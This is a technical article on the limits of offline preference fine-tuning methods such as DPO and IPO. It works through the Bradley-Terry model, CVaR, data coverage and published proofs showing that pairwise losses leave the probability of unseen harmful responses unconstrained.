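# What offline preference data can guarantee about rare harmful responses

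## Preference pairs, tail risk and coverage

Preference fine-tuning takes place after a large language model has learned to predict text. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and adjust the model to favour responses like the better ones. In offline training, the pairs come from a fixed dataset and the model generates no new responses. On-policy training instead uses fresh responses sampled from the model as it changes. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes current systems as sequences of stages that mix offline data, preference training and online reinforcement learning, so offline pairs are usually one part of the training.

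Safety depends on more than average quality. Suppose a model answers household questions well, but once in every thousand times someone asks how to clean a stained bath, it recommends mixing two products that give off a toxic gas. The preference data may contain no such answer. The question is whether training on those data can still keep the probability of that answer low.

### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

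Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt x, two responses, and a label marking which response won (y_w) and which lost (y_l). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard recipe, in which the responses are sampled from the reference model π_ref, the model before preference training, and human labellers compare them. Many developers instead reuse a public dataset, whose responses another model may have written. The sampling distribution, from which the responses in the data came, has its own symbol, μ, because it may differ from π_ref.

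Preference data contains only a few responses per prompt, a tiny fraction of those a model could give. In one experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 review openings and formed all six possible pairs from each set of four.

To turn labels into something a model can learn from, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that labellers choose according to the gap between two rewards:

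P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal reward are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of one gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of three gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level. A single label also doesn't show how bad the losing response was, so a clumsy answer and a dangerous one get the same label if each loses its only comparison.

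### Deriving direct preference optimization

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model by minimizing a loss on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss in four steps.

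The first step writes down what RLHF tries to achieve. Call the model under training the policy, π, since it is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which is the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from the trained policy π. It grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and β sets its weight. The forward KL divergence swaps the two models, averaging log [π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)] over responses drawn from π_ref. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Importance of Online Data* that measuring the reverse KL takes new samples from π, whereas samples from π_ref suffice for the forward KL.

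The second step solves this problem exactly. The best policy is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, rearrange the objective for a given prompt into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_r. In words, the optimal policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by an exponential in the reward. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every string the model could write.

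The third step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

The reward is now a log-ratio of two probabilities plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The log-ratio term, β log (π/π_ref), is called the implicit reward.

The fourth step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels in the difference. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

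−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

The loss on a preference pair depends only on the probabilities that the model being trained and the reference model each assign to the two responses. These take little computation to obtain from any language model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly.

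The cancellation of Z(x) makes DPO practical, but Z(x) was the only term in the derivation that involved responses outside the pair. The loss also has no explicit KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, through the presence of π_ref in the loss. How strongly it constrains the policy depends partly on β, which Rafailov and colleagues set to 0.1 by default. At that value, a reward gap of one, which is only a 73% preference, corresponds to a log-ratio gap of ten, so the policy's odds between the two responses must differ from the reference model's by a factor of about 22,000.

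The derivation that DPO and RLHF share an optimum also assumes that the implicit reward is correct for every response, up to the prompt constant. Song and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They argue that a supervised method can at best be accurate on average over the distribution that produced its data.

### Tail risk and CVaR

Tail risk is a property of the responses that the trained policy π gives. For a fixed prompt, scoring many responses sampled from π gives a distribution, and the tail is its bad end, here the harmful responses of low probability. The worst responses in the dataset describe the tail of μ, which can be quite different from the tail of π.

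The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst α share of cases. It comes from finance, where *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev) proposed choosing portfolios to minimise it. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) calls the same quantity expected shortfall and describes it as the "average loss in the worst 100α% cases".

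In the bath example, the average and CVaR rank two policies differently. Suppose a sound answer scores 1 and the toxic mixture scores −100. The first policy gives the toxic mixture with probability 1 in 1,000 and a sound answer otherwise, so its average score is 0.899. The second policy always gives the same safe but unhelpful answer, which scores 0.85, so it does worse on average. At α = 1%, however, the second policy has the higher CVaR. The worst 1% of the first policy's responses are one-tenth toxic mixtures and nine-tenths sound answers, so its CVaR is 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 1 = −9.1, while the second policy's is still 0.85. At α = 0.1%, the first policy's CVaR falls to −100 because the worst 0.1% of its responses are all toxic mixtures.

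CVaR is often defined as the average of all outcomes at or below the α-quantile, the value that marks off the worst α share. This shorthand can give the wrong answer when many outcomes share the same value, as they do here. In the example, the 1% quantile is 1 and every response scores 1 or less, so the shorthand gives the plain average, 0.899. Acerbi and Tasche's definition avoids this error by counting only enough of the outcomes at the quantile to fill the worst α share. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) print the shorthand in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, but they optimise a different formula, due to Rockafellar and others, which gives the correct −9.1.

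They use CVaR because a limit on average harm lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, but they measure a different tail.

### Rare responses and rare prompts

A harm rate of 1 in 1,000 can mean that every prompt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harmful response, or that one prompt in 1,000 always produces a harmful response and the rest are safe. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. With the scores above and α = 1%, this gives −9.1 when the harm is spread over all prompts. When the harm is confined to one prompt in 1,000, that prompt has a CVaR of −100, the other 999 have a CVaR of 1, and the average is 0.899, the same as the ordinary mean score.

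Chaudhary and colleagues instead rank a batch of responses to many different prompts and train on the worst of the batch. Pooling responses this way gives −9.1 in both cases. Their experiments mostly concern difficult prompts. Small models had to continue hostile film reviews or toxic comments in a positive or civil way, and risk-averse training helped most on the prompts that the researchers ranked as riskiest. These results are evidence about bad responses that are rare because few prompts cause them, but they provide little evidence about the one bad answer in a thousand to an ordinary question.

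The two kinds of rarity also leave different gaps in a preference dataset. If μ gives the toxic mixture with probability 1 in 1,000 and the dataset holds two responses per prompt, about one prompt in 500 will have a harmful response in its pair, so a large dataset will contain some. If harm depends on an unusual prompt, the dataset may not include that prompt, and would then have no comparisons between responses to it.

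### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the sampling distribution μ represents the responses that a policy π produces. Its basic measure is the ratio π(y|x) / μ(y|x). A ratio of 1,000 means the policy gives a response a thousand times as often as the source of the data did, so the data contain little evidence about that response relative to how often the policy gives it.

Theorists condense these ratios into a single coefficient in more than one way. Song and colleagues take the largest ratio over all prompts and responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, take the average ratio over responses drawn from π. (Both works set μ equal to π_ref in these definitions.) For rare harm the choice matters a good deal. Suppose μ recommends the toxic mixture once in a million responses, π recommends it once in a thousand, and the two otherwise agree.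 The largest ratio is 1,000. The average is about 2, because the mixture contributes 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 and everything else together contributes about 1. A coefficient of 2 would normally count as good coverage, yet a dangerous answer has become a thousand times more likely. (Subtract one from the average ratio and the result is, in its usual normalisation, the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large ratios more than KL does.)

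A second choice is which policies the data must cover. All-policy coverage requires a modest coefficient for every policy that training might return. If one of those policies always recommends the toxic mixture, its coefficient is a million on either definition, and the condition fails in practice. In effect, the data source would have to give every response, including harmful ones, a reasonable probability. Single-policy coverage requires the data to cover only one chosen policy, typically a good one that training should match. This condition is easily met if the chosen policy never recommends the mixture. Song and colleagues also use an intermediate condition, which requires coverage of every policy within a given reverse KL distance of π_ref.

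These conditions matter because the amount of data a method needs grows with the coefficient. Huang and colleagues explain that methods tend to need all-policy coverage if they use their estimates without allowing for error. With only single-policy coverage, a method typically needs some form of pessimism, which means estimating a response's value at the low end of the range the data allow.

A response can be missing in two senses. It is unseen if it does not occur in the preference dataset, and it is outside the support if it has zero probability under μ, in which case no amount of data would contain it. The toxic mixture has a probability of one in a million, so it is inside the support, but a collection of 100,000 responses to the bath question would still lack it about nine times in ten.

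Language models give every string of words some positive probability, and both Rafailov and colleagues and Huang and colleagues assume this of π_ref in their theory. If the data are sampled from π_ref without truncation, then no response lies outside the support. Responses can get zero probability when the sampling software discards unlikely words, or when someone filters harmful text out of the dataset. Song and colleagues consider it common for the data to cover less than π_ref does, either because the data were collected beforehand or because π_ref gives some responses so little probability that they never appear. A proof about responses outside the support therefore does not automatically apply to responses that are in the support but missing from the data, which more data could in principle reveal.

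### The claim under examination

Song and colleagues attribute the weakness of methods like DPO to their regularisation, which penalises leaving the reference model only under the data distribution. The claim at issue here goes further. In its strong form, it is that offline preference training offers no bound on unseen harm. The argument is that an offline pairwise objective compares probabilities only for the responses in its pairs, so training does not constrain the probability of a harmful response that no pair contains. On this argument, no risk-averse term added to the objective can change that.

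Researchers do add such terms. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) adds a risk measure to DPO itself, which is the case the claim addresses. The CVaR methods of Chaudhary and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues differ because both sample responses from the policy during training and can score them.

Whether the strong form is true depends on three questions. The first is mathematical and asks which probabilities the loss determines and which can differ between two policies that fit the pairs equally well. The second is how training changes the probabilities of responses that do not appear in the loss. A network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so an update on one pair also changes these probabilities, and experiments are needed to find out how. The third is what a developer gains by adding fresh samples from the model, or pessimism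 about responses that the data barely support, to the offline recipe.

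## Proofs that pairwise losses leave unseen responses free

Collecting the terms of the DPO loss for one pair gives

−log σ( β log [ π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ] − β log [ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

A pairwise loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the two responses in each pair. Halving both probabilities changes neither the ratio nor the loss. The freed probability can go to any response outside the pairs, because those responses don't appear in the loss. The published proofs rely on this observation and differ mainly in how much data and accuracy they assume.

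### The scaling argument

Let S be the set of responses to a given prompt that occur in the dataset. For any policy π, we can multiply the probability of every response in S by the same number c, with 0 < c < 1, and distribute the freed probability among responses outside S in any way. The probability ratio within each pair stays the same because c cancels, so the new policy has exactly the same loss as π for any labels and any β. If π minimises the loss, the new policy does too. The factor c can also exceed one, up to the point where the responses in S have all the probability. The total probability of unseen responses can therefore be anything from zero to just below one for the same loss.

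Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, W, L and H. The data pair W, the preferred answer, with L, the rejected one. H is harmful and does not appear in the data. Let β be 0.1.

| Policy | W | L | H | Ratio W/L | DPO loss | Reverse KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 1.54 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.604 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 10 | 0.604 | 3.78 |
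| C | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 | 10 | 0.604 | 0.25 |

Policies A and B both make W ten times as likely as L. The reference ratio is 1.54, so the log-ratio gap is log(10/1.54) = 1.87. Multiplying by β gives 0.187, and −log σ(0.187) is 0.604. Policy B is policy A with the probabilities of W and L divided by nine and the remaining probability moved to H. This raises the chance of harm from 1% to 89% without changing the loss. Policy C has the same loss and no chance of harm, so harm doesn't lower the loss either.

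Going from A to B lowers the implicit rewards of W and L by the same amount, β log 9, or about 0.22. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they cannot detect this shift. The shift corresponds to the constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined. This constant does not affect how responses are ranked, but because a policy's probabilities must add up to one, it determines how much probability is left for responses outside the data.

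Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an objective that does distinguish the two policies, since its KL penalty is 0.02 for A and 0.38 for B. But that distinction carries over to DPO only if DPO's implicit reward is also correct for H, and a dataset without H gives no reason to expect that.

Several groups have stated the argument in general form. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that multiplying a policy by any positive constant leaves the DPO objective unchanged. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a version with a separate factor for each prompt in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They warn of a possible blind spot among responses that π_ref can produce but the preference data do not cover. Such gaps may occur when people, rather than the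 model, wrote the responses in the data.

Suppose we add one more pair to the data, recording that W beat H. The loss on that pair is 0.67 for policy A and 1.06 for policy B, so the two policies no longer tie. But the new pair constrains only the exact response H. If every string has its own freely adjustable probability, a reworded version of the same dangerous advice is another unseen response, and the scaling argument still applies to it.

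### What unlimited data would settle

Even infinite data leave the freedom of policy B intact if μ gives H zero probability. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, examine an infinite dataset whose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They show that minimising the loss then gives any two responses in the support of μ the same probability ratio as in the optimal policy π*. The trained policy is therefore a scaled copy of π* within that support, but it can assign probability in any way outside it, with the scale factor adjusting so that the total is one.

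To guarantee convergence to π*, Xiong and colleagues require the ratio π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) to be finite for every response. For language models, this condition is stronger than the single-policy coverage it resembles. When rewards are finite, π* gives a positive probability to every string that π_ref does, so μ must also give every string a positive probability.

Calandriello and colleagues prove that offline DPO has infinitely many solutions if μ gives some response zero probability, and that some of these solutions give the sampled responses arbitrarily little probability. They also prove that the solution is unique and equals the RLHF optimum if μ gives every response a positive probability and the Bradley-Terry model holds.

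The uniqueness result applies to data sampled from a language model without truncation, so for such data the freedom disappears in the limit of infinite data. It remains in any dataset a developer could collect, because the scaling argument applies to any unseen response.

### One label per pair

If labellers compared W with L many times and chose W in 54.7% of cases, policies A and B would exactly minimise the average loss, because σ(0.187) = 0.547. Real datasets usually have one label for each pair, or at most a few. If W won the only comparison, the dataset records a 100% preference, and the loss −log σ(z) keeps falling as z grows, so no finite ratio minimises it. In the example, reducing the loss to 0.01 would require odds of W over L about 10²⁰ times those of the reference model.

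In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), Fisch, Zayats and colleagues assume that there are no prompts, no response appears in more than one pair, and each response has its own parameter. They show that every global minimiser then makes the odds of winner over loser infinite relative to the reference model, for any positive β, though training can only approach this limit. The global minimisers are all the policies that give the losing responses zero probability and each winning response some positive probability, however small. Such a policy can therefore put nearly all its probability on responses that never appear in the dataset, leaving the preferred responses almost as rare as the rejected ones.

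Single labels don't widen the range open to H, which already ran from zero to almost one. With repeated labels, β and the observed preference rate together determine how far the odds between W and L should move. With single labels, those odds have no stopping point, whatever the value of β. Fisch and colleagues point out that β can slow the approach to a degenerate policy but cannot change where the approach ends. The policy can also minimize the loss by reducing L's probability to zero, as long as W's probability stays positive.

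The assumption that pairs share no responses can sometimes be dropped. In the film-review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, each response appeared in three pairs. If all the labels for a prompt agree with a single ranking, the reward gaps can still all grow together, and the loss has no finite minimiser. Contradictory labels can stop this growth. If W beats L, L beats a third response and that response beats W, no policy can fit all three comparisons perfectly, and the best ratios are finite.

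*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the reinforcement learning algorithm most commonly used in RLHF. In the example, the reference model gives probability 0.5 to each of two responses and zero to a third, and the dataset is one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives the first two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is zero whenever b is zero and a is positive. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimises the loss, although it gives the third response 90% of the time and the reference model never does. RLHF could not return this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives the third response a positive probability.

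Xu and colleagues use the example to prove that the policies RLHF can reach are a strict subset of the DPO minimisers. The proof depends on the reference model giving a response zero probability. If π_ref gives every response a positive probability, any policy that fits the pairs is also the exact RLHF optimum for a reward model that fits them equally well, β log(π/π_ref). For example, RLHF would return the earlier Policy B if its reward model scored H about 0.63 above W. RLHF therefore has the same gap as DPO when its reward model is unconstrained on unseen responses. This comparison leaves out what RLHF gains from bounded rewards and fresh samples, which is part of the theory of on-policy training.

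### What a squared loss repairs

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses the missing stopping point. As Calandriello and colleagues present it, with β in place of their symbol, IPO replaces the DPO loss on each pair with

( log [ π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ] − log [ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] − 1/(2β) )².

The loss is smallest when the log-ratio gap equals 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which makes the odds of W over L about 148 times those under the reference model. The loss rises if the gap exceeds the target, so a single label no longer pushes the ratio to infinity, and the optimum still depends on β. Calandriello and colleagues regard this as the regularisation towards π_ref that the DPO loss lacks on a finite dataset.

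IPO's regularisation constrains only the ratios within pairs. In the example, the target corresponds to a W/L ratio of about 228. The policies (0.986, 0.004, 0.010) and (0.1095, 0.0005, 0.89) both meet it, to rounding, and have an IPO loss of zero. The scaling argument depends only on probabilities entering the loss as ratios, so it still holds when a parabola replaces the logistic curve. It also applies to sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), in the version that Calandriello and colleagues compare with DPO. That version applies a hinge loss to the same ratio, and the loss for a pair is zero once the log-ratio gap reaches 1/β.

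More data does not help IPO either if coverage is missing. Song and colleagues consider a policy that minimises the IPO loss exactly over the whole data distribution, with a reference model that gives probability ½ to each of y₁ and y₂ and zero to y₃. If y₁ beats y₂ with probability p, the minimiser has log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = (p − ½)/β. (Their proof has p/β instead, which does not affect the argument.) This equation fixes only the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂), so the probability of y₃ remains free.

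### Accurate rewards on the data

One objection to the constructions in which a loser's probability falls to zero is that they rely on a model that has learned the rewards badly. Song and colleagues raise this objection against earlier counterexamples, including that of Xu and colleagues. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference that holds with certainty implies an infinite gap in reward, but real rewards are presumably bounded. They therefore bound the true reward and assume that DPO has learned it well, meaning that the squared difference between the implicit and true rewards, averaged over responses from π_ref, is at most ε. This assumption covers even the additive constant in the reward, which comparisons cannot reveal, so it favors DPO more than the training data could justify.

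Under this assumption, they prove that DPO can still return a policy whose value under the RLHF objective is minus infinity. The construction again has three responses, of which π_ref covers only y₁ and y₂. The optimal policy gives y₃ zero probability. If the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both √ε lower than under the optimal policy, the average squared error is exactly ε, so the accuracy assumption holds. But this error multiplies the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ by exp(−√ε/β), so they no longer sum to one. The remainder, 1 − exp(−√ε/β), goes to y₃.

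Accuracy on the data does not prevent y₃ from gaining probability, because the average contains no term for y₃. Small errors on the covered responses can leave some probability unassigned, and the assumption allows it to go to an uncovered response. At β = 0.1, an average squared error of 0.01 allows 63% of the probability to move to y₃. An error of 0.0001 allows 9.5%, and an error of 0.000001 allows 1%.

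The value is minus infinity because the KL penalty is infinite whenever y₃ has any probability, since π_ref gave it none. The reward doesn't affect this, so the value would be the same if y₃ were an excellent answer, or if it appeared only once in a billion responses. In this construction, better accuracy reduces the escaping probability, so the result is weaker as a claim about harm than as a claim about the RLHF objective.

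Ordinary preference data doesn't provide that reassurance, because comparisons can make the differences between rewards accurate but not their common level. The scaling argument applies again here: if the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both too low by the same large constant, the difference between them is still correct, but an arbitrarily large share of their probability can move to y₃.

In a language model, y₃ has a tiny probability under π_ref instead of zero. Song and colleagues use a second construction for this case to show that the forward KL can be arbitrarily large. They take a response with probability 1/n⁴ under π_ref and let its implicit reward be too high by n, with all other rewards correct. The average squared error is n² × 1/n⁴ = 1/n², which shrinks as n grows. But the policy multiplies the response's probability by exp(n/β) before normalising, and exp(n/β) eventually grows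 much faster than n⁴. With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the average squared error is only 0.01, but the policy gives almost all its probability to a response that the reference model gave once in 10,000 times.

Much less extreme errors can also make a toxic answer likely, even when every response is within the support. Suppose the toxic answer has a probability of one in a million under π_ref. Overestimating its reward by 1.38 raises its probability to about 50% at β = 0.1. This error adds 1.38² divided by a million, or about two in a million, to the average squared error. Because the average weights each response by its probability under the data distribution, it can remain small despite large errors on rare responses.

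### When global coverage is enough

Song and colleagues also prove a converse, which assumes all-policy coverage (they call it global coverage). If the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most C for any policy π, and the implicit reward has an average squared error of at most ε, then the DPO policy's value under the RLHF objective is within a constant times C√ε of the optimum.

The proof has three steps. First, the DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so its shortfall under the true reward is at most the average difference between the reward errors on two responses, one drawn from π* and one from the DPO policy. Second, this average is at most the square root of the average squared difference. Third, global coverage relates this bound to the accuracy assumption, which applies to responses from π_ref. Replacing each of the two policies with π_ref increases the average square by a factor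 of at most C, so the two replacements give C², which becomes C outside the square root. The proof uses only differences between reward errors, so accuracy up to a constant is enough.

Together, the results show that global coverage is sufficient for DPO's guarantee, and necessary in the sense that the guarantee can fail completely without it. Language models formally meet this condition because C is finite, but C is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. It is at least one divided by the probability of the least likely response. For a reply of a hundred words, each with a probability of one in ten, that is already 10¹⁰⁰.

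Even if the toxic answer, at one in a million, were the rarest response, the theorem would guarantee little. With C at a million and ε at two in a million, C√ε is about 1,400, which is too large to constrain rewards on a scale of about one. Reducing it to 0.01 would require an ε of 10⁻¹⁶. The statistical bound that Song and colleagues cite for reward learning is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so guaranteeing that ε would take 10¹⁶ comparisons, ignoring constants.

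### Existence and training

The negative proofs either construct a bad policy with the lowest loss or describe a set of minimisers that contains bad policies. A low loss alone therefore cannot guarantee that the probability of H is low. None of the proofs shows that training arrives at a policy like B. Policy C has the same loss as B, and which one training reaches depends on the starting point, the optimiser and the structure of the network.

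The three-response example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and gradient descent starts at the reference model. Each step on the DPO loss raises W's score, lowers L's by the same amount and leaves H's unchanged. When W is ten times as likely as L, the policy is about (0.904, 0.090, 0.006), so the probability of H has fallen from 1% to 0.6%. Policy B has the same loss as this policy, but gradient descent does not come close to it. Further training on the same pair reduces the probability of H towards zero.

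The probability of harm also depends on the reference model's starting probabilities. If the model assigns 0.01 to the preferred answer W, 0.98 to the rejected answer L and 0.01 to the harmful answer H, the early training steps take more probability from L than they add to W. The rest goes to H, whose probability rises to 0.048 before falling again.

Kim and colleagues derive a general result that one step of gradient descent leaves a response's probability unchanged if the data distribution never produces that response. Their derivation treats each response's probability as free to change independently of the others. But probabilities must add up to one, so the result holds exactly only if the changes to the seen responses cancel, and in the example above they don't quite. The result is still a reasonable approximation for a single small step, and it suggests that training is unlikely to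 lead to policy B. It also implies that a response that was already too likely in the reference model would stay too likely.

Some of the papers' conclusions go further than their proofs. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO is prone to favour responses outside the data distribution, and Fisch and colleagues expect degeneration on typical preference datasets unless developers add more regularisation. Both claims are about what training does, so they need experimental support. Fisch and colleagues argue that their set-up is closer to practice than it looks, because a language model has billions of parameters and far fewer preference pairs. But a network's responses share those parameters instead of each having its own, so many of the policies that the scaling argument constructs may be unattainable.

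In another three-response example from Song and colleagues, shared weights let data on two responses determine the probability of the third. Each response has two numerical features, (1, 0) for y₁, (½, ½) for y₂ and (0, 1) for y₃, and its log-probability is a weighted sum of those features, up to a common constant. Because y₂ lies exactly halfway between the others, the ratio of y₁'s probability to y₂'s equals the ratio of y₂'s to y₃'s for any weights. Data that compare only y₁ and y₂ therefore fix the probability of y₃ as well, and no choice of weights can shift probability to y₃ without changing the first ratio.

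Song and colleagues present the example as a case where DPO correctly raises the probability of an unseen best response. With the reward weights they print, the rewards for y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 10, 5.5 and 1, so y₃ is the worst response and training lowers its probability. Reversing the weights gives the case they describe. Either way, the model extends the trend from y₁ to y₂ to y₃, which is safe only if the true reward follows the same trend. If labellers prefer y₂ to y₁ because y₂ is more direct, and y₃ is even more direct but dangerous, fitting the one observed pair makes y₃ the most likely response.

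## Which risk terms reach unseen responses

The strong form of the claim covers any risk-averse term added to an offline objective. Whether a term can limit an unseen response depends on which of the policy's probabilities its formula uses. Risk terms fall into three groups on this basis. Margin terms use only the gap between the two responses in each preference pair. Next-token terms use the policy's full distribution over next tokens at each point in a response from the data. Sampled-response terms use responses that the policy generates, with a score for each.

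### Margin terms

In DPO, a pair's margin is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, and the loss averages −log σ(margin) over all pairs. A risk-averse developer could instead average only the worst α share of those losses, train on the single worst pair, or replace −log σ with a steeper curve that penalizes negative margins more.

All these objectives depend on the policy only through the margins, so the scaling argument applies to them unchanged. Policies A and B in the three-response example have the same margin, so any term computed from it has the same value for both, even though B produces the harmful response 89 times as often.

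Margin terms guard against badly fitted pairs. Suppose 99 out of 100 pairs have a loss of 0.1 and the last has a loss of 3. The average loss is 0.129, but CVaR over the worst 1% is 3, so training concentrates on the last pair, which may record a mistaken label about punctuation. A pair in which a dangerous answer clearly lost adds nothing to the worst 1%, because the policy already ranks its two responses correctly. The tail consists of fitting errors across the dataset. Reducing them may help on neglected prompts, but it does not limit bad outputs.

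In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) work out how the effect of risk depends on where it enters a pairwise loss. They treat fine-tuning as a game in which the policy's responses compete with an opponent's, and a preference model gives each response's chance of winning. Their main loss is a form of IPO in which the target for each pair's log-ratio gap is the difference between the two responses' win rates against the opponent, divided by β. They say the same construction works for DPO and several other losses.

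In their analysis, a risk measure over prompts or over response pairs leaves the optimum for each prompt where it was and affects only the course of training. At that optimum every pair meets its target, so every squared error is zero, and the average of the worst errors is zero as well. (A network that can't meet every target might still end up somewhere different.)

Applying a risk measure over the opponent's responses changes the optimum because it changes the targets. For example, a response that wins 50% of the time against every opponent response has the same average win rate as one that wins 90% of the time against half of them and 10% against the rest. But CVaR at α = 50% is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so training favours the consistent one.

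The new targets still don't constrain the probabilities of unseen responses. Horwitz and colleagues write the gradient of their loss as a matrix, built from the sampled response pairs, multiplied by the policy's distance from its targets. The matrix has a row of zeros for any response that never appears in a pair. It also cancels any constant added to the log-probabilities of all the sampled responses, which is the scaling argument in matrix form. Risk over the opponent can therefore constrain a harmful response's probability only if the sampled pairs include that response.

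The scaling argument does not apply to a term that depends on the absolute probability of a seen response. In the three-response example, holding W at 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for L and H together. But this kind of limit is very weak for real text. If a policy gives each of the 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a data response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 3 in 100,000. Even a policy that fits the data closely therefore puts nearly all its probability on responses outside the data.

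### Next-token terms and Ra-DPO

At each prefix (the prompt plus the response so far), a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It computes this whole distribution whenever it evaluates a response from the data, so a loss can use all of it without sampling. The distribution includes tokens that the data response did not use, and an unseen response could branch off with any of them.

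Ra-DPO, the method in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, uses these distributions. A nested risk measure applies at every step of a sequence, whereas a static measure applies once to the finished outcome. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) warn in *RA-PbRL*, the source of Ra-DPO's nested measure, that such measures are hard to interpret. Two policies with the same distribution of outcomes can receive different values, so a nested CVaR is not the average harm of the worst α share of responses.

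For a data response y with T tokens, Ra-DPO defines the sequential risk ratio

D(x, y) = Σₜ Φ( log [ π_ref(z | x, y₍<t₎) / π(z | x, y₍<t₎) ] ), with t running from 1 to T.

Here y₍<t₎ is the response before token t, z is a next token drawn from the reference model, and Φ is a risk measure such as CVaR. If Φ is a plain average, as in the earlier method token-level DPO (TDPO), each term is the forward KL between the two models' next-token distributions.

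Ra-DPO has two losses. With u for the pair's margin, the first is

−log σ( u − β D(x, y_l) + β D(x, y_w) ).

The second is

−log σ( u − λ [ β D(x, y_l) − sg( β D(x, y_w) ) ] ),

where λ is a weight between 0.3 and 0.9 in the experiments. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that training treats the bracketed quantity as a fixed number and makes no attempt to change it.

Both losses fall as the expression inside σ rises, so the signs inside it show where each loss discourages drift. The first loss falls when D decreases along the rejected response or increases along the preferred one, so it penalises drift on the prefixes of rejected responses and rewards it on the prefixes of preferred ones. The penalty and the reward cancel on any prefix the two responses share. The two responses always share the bare prompt, so the first loss has no drift penalty on the opening token of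 a response.

The stop-gradient in the second loss removes the reward for drift along the preferred response, so that drift changes only the pair's weight in training. The penalty for drift along the rejected response remains, and it now also applies to prefixes the two responses share, including the bare prompt. Ra-DPO therefore suppresses deviation from the reference model only on the prefixes of rejected responses, although the paper describes the suppression without this limit.

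Even there, the penalty may be slight. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a million at one such prefix, and the policy raises it to 5% and multiplies every other token's probability by 0.95. For the other tokens, log(π_ref/π) is 0.051. For the raised token it is −10.8, but the average weights that value by one in a million. With a plain average, the penalty is therefore about 0.05 nats (units of natural logarithm), or 0.005 in the loss after multiplying by β = 0.1.

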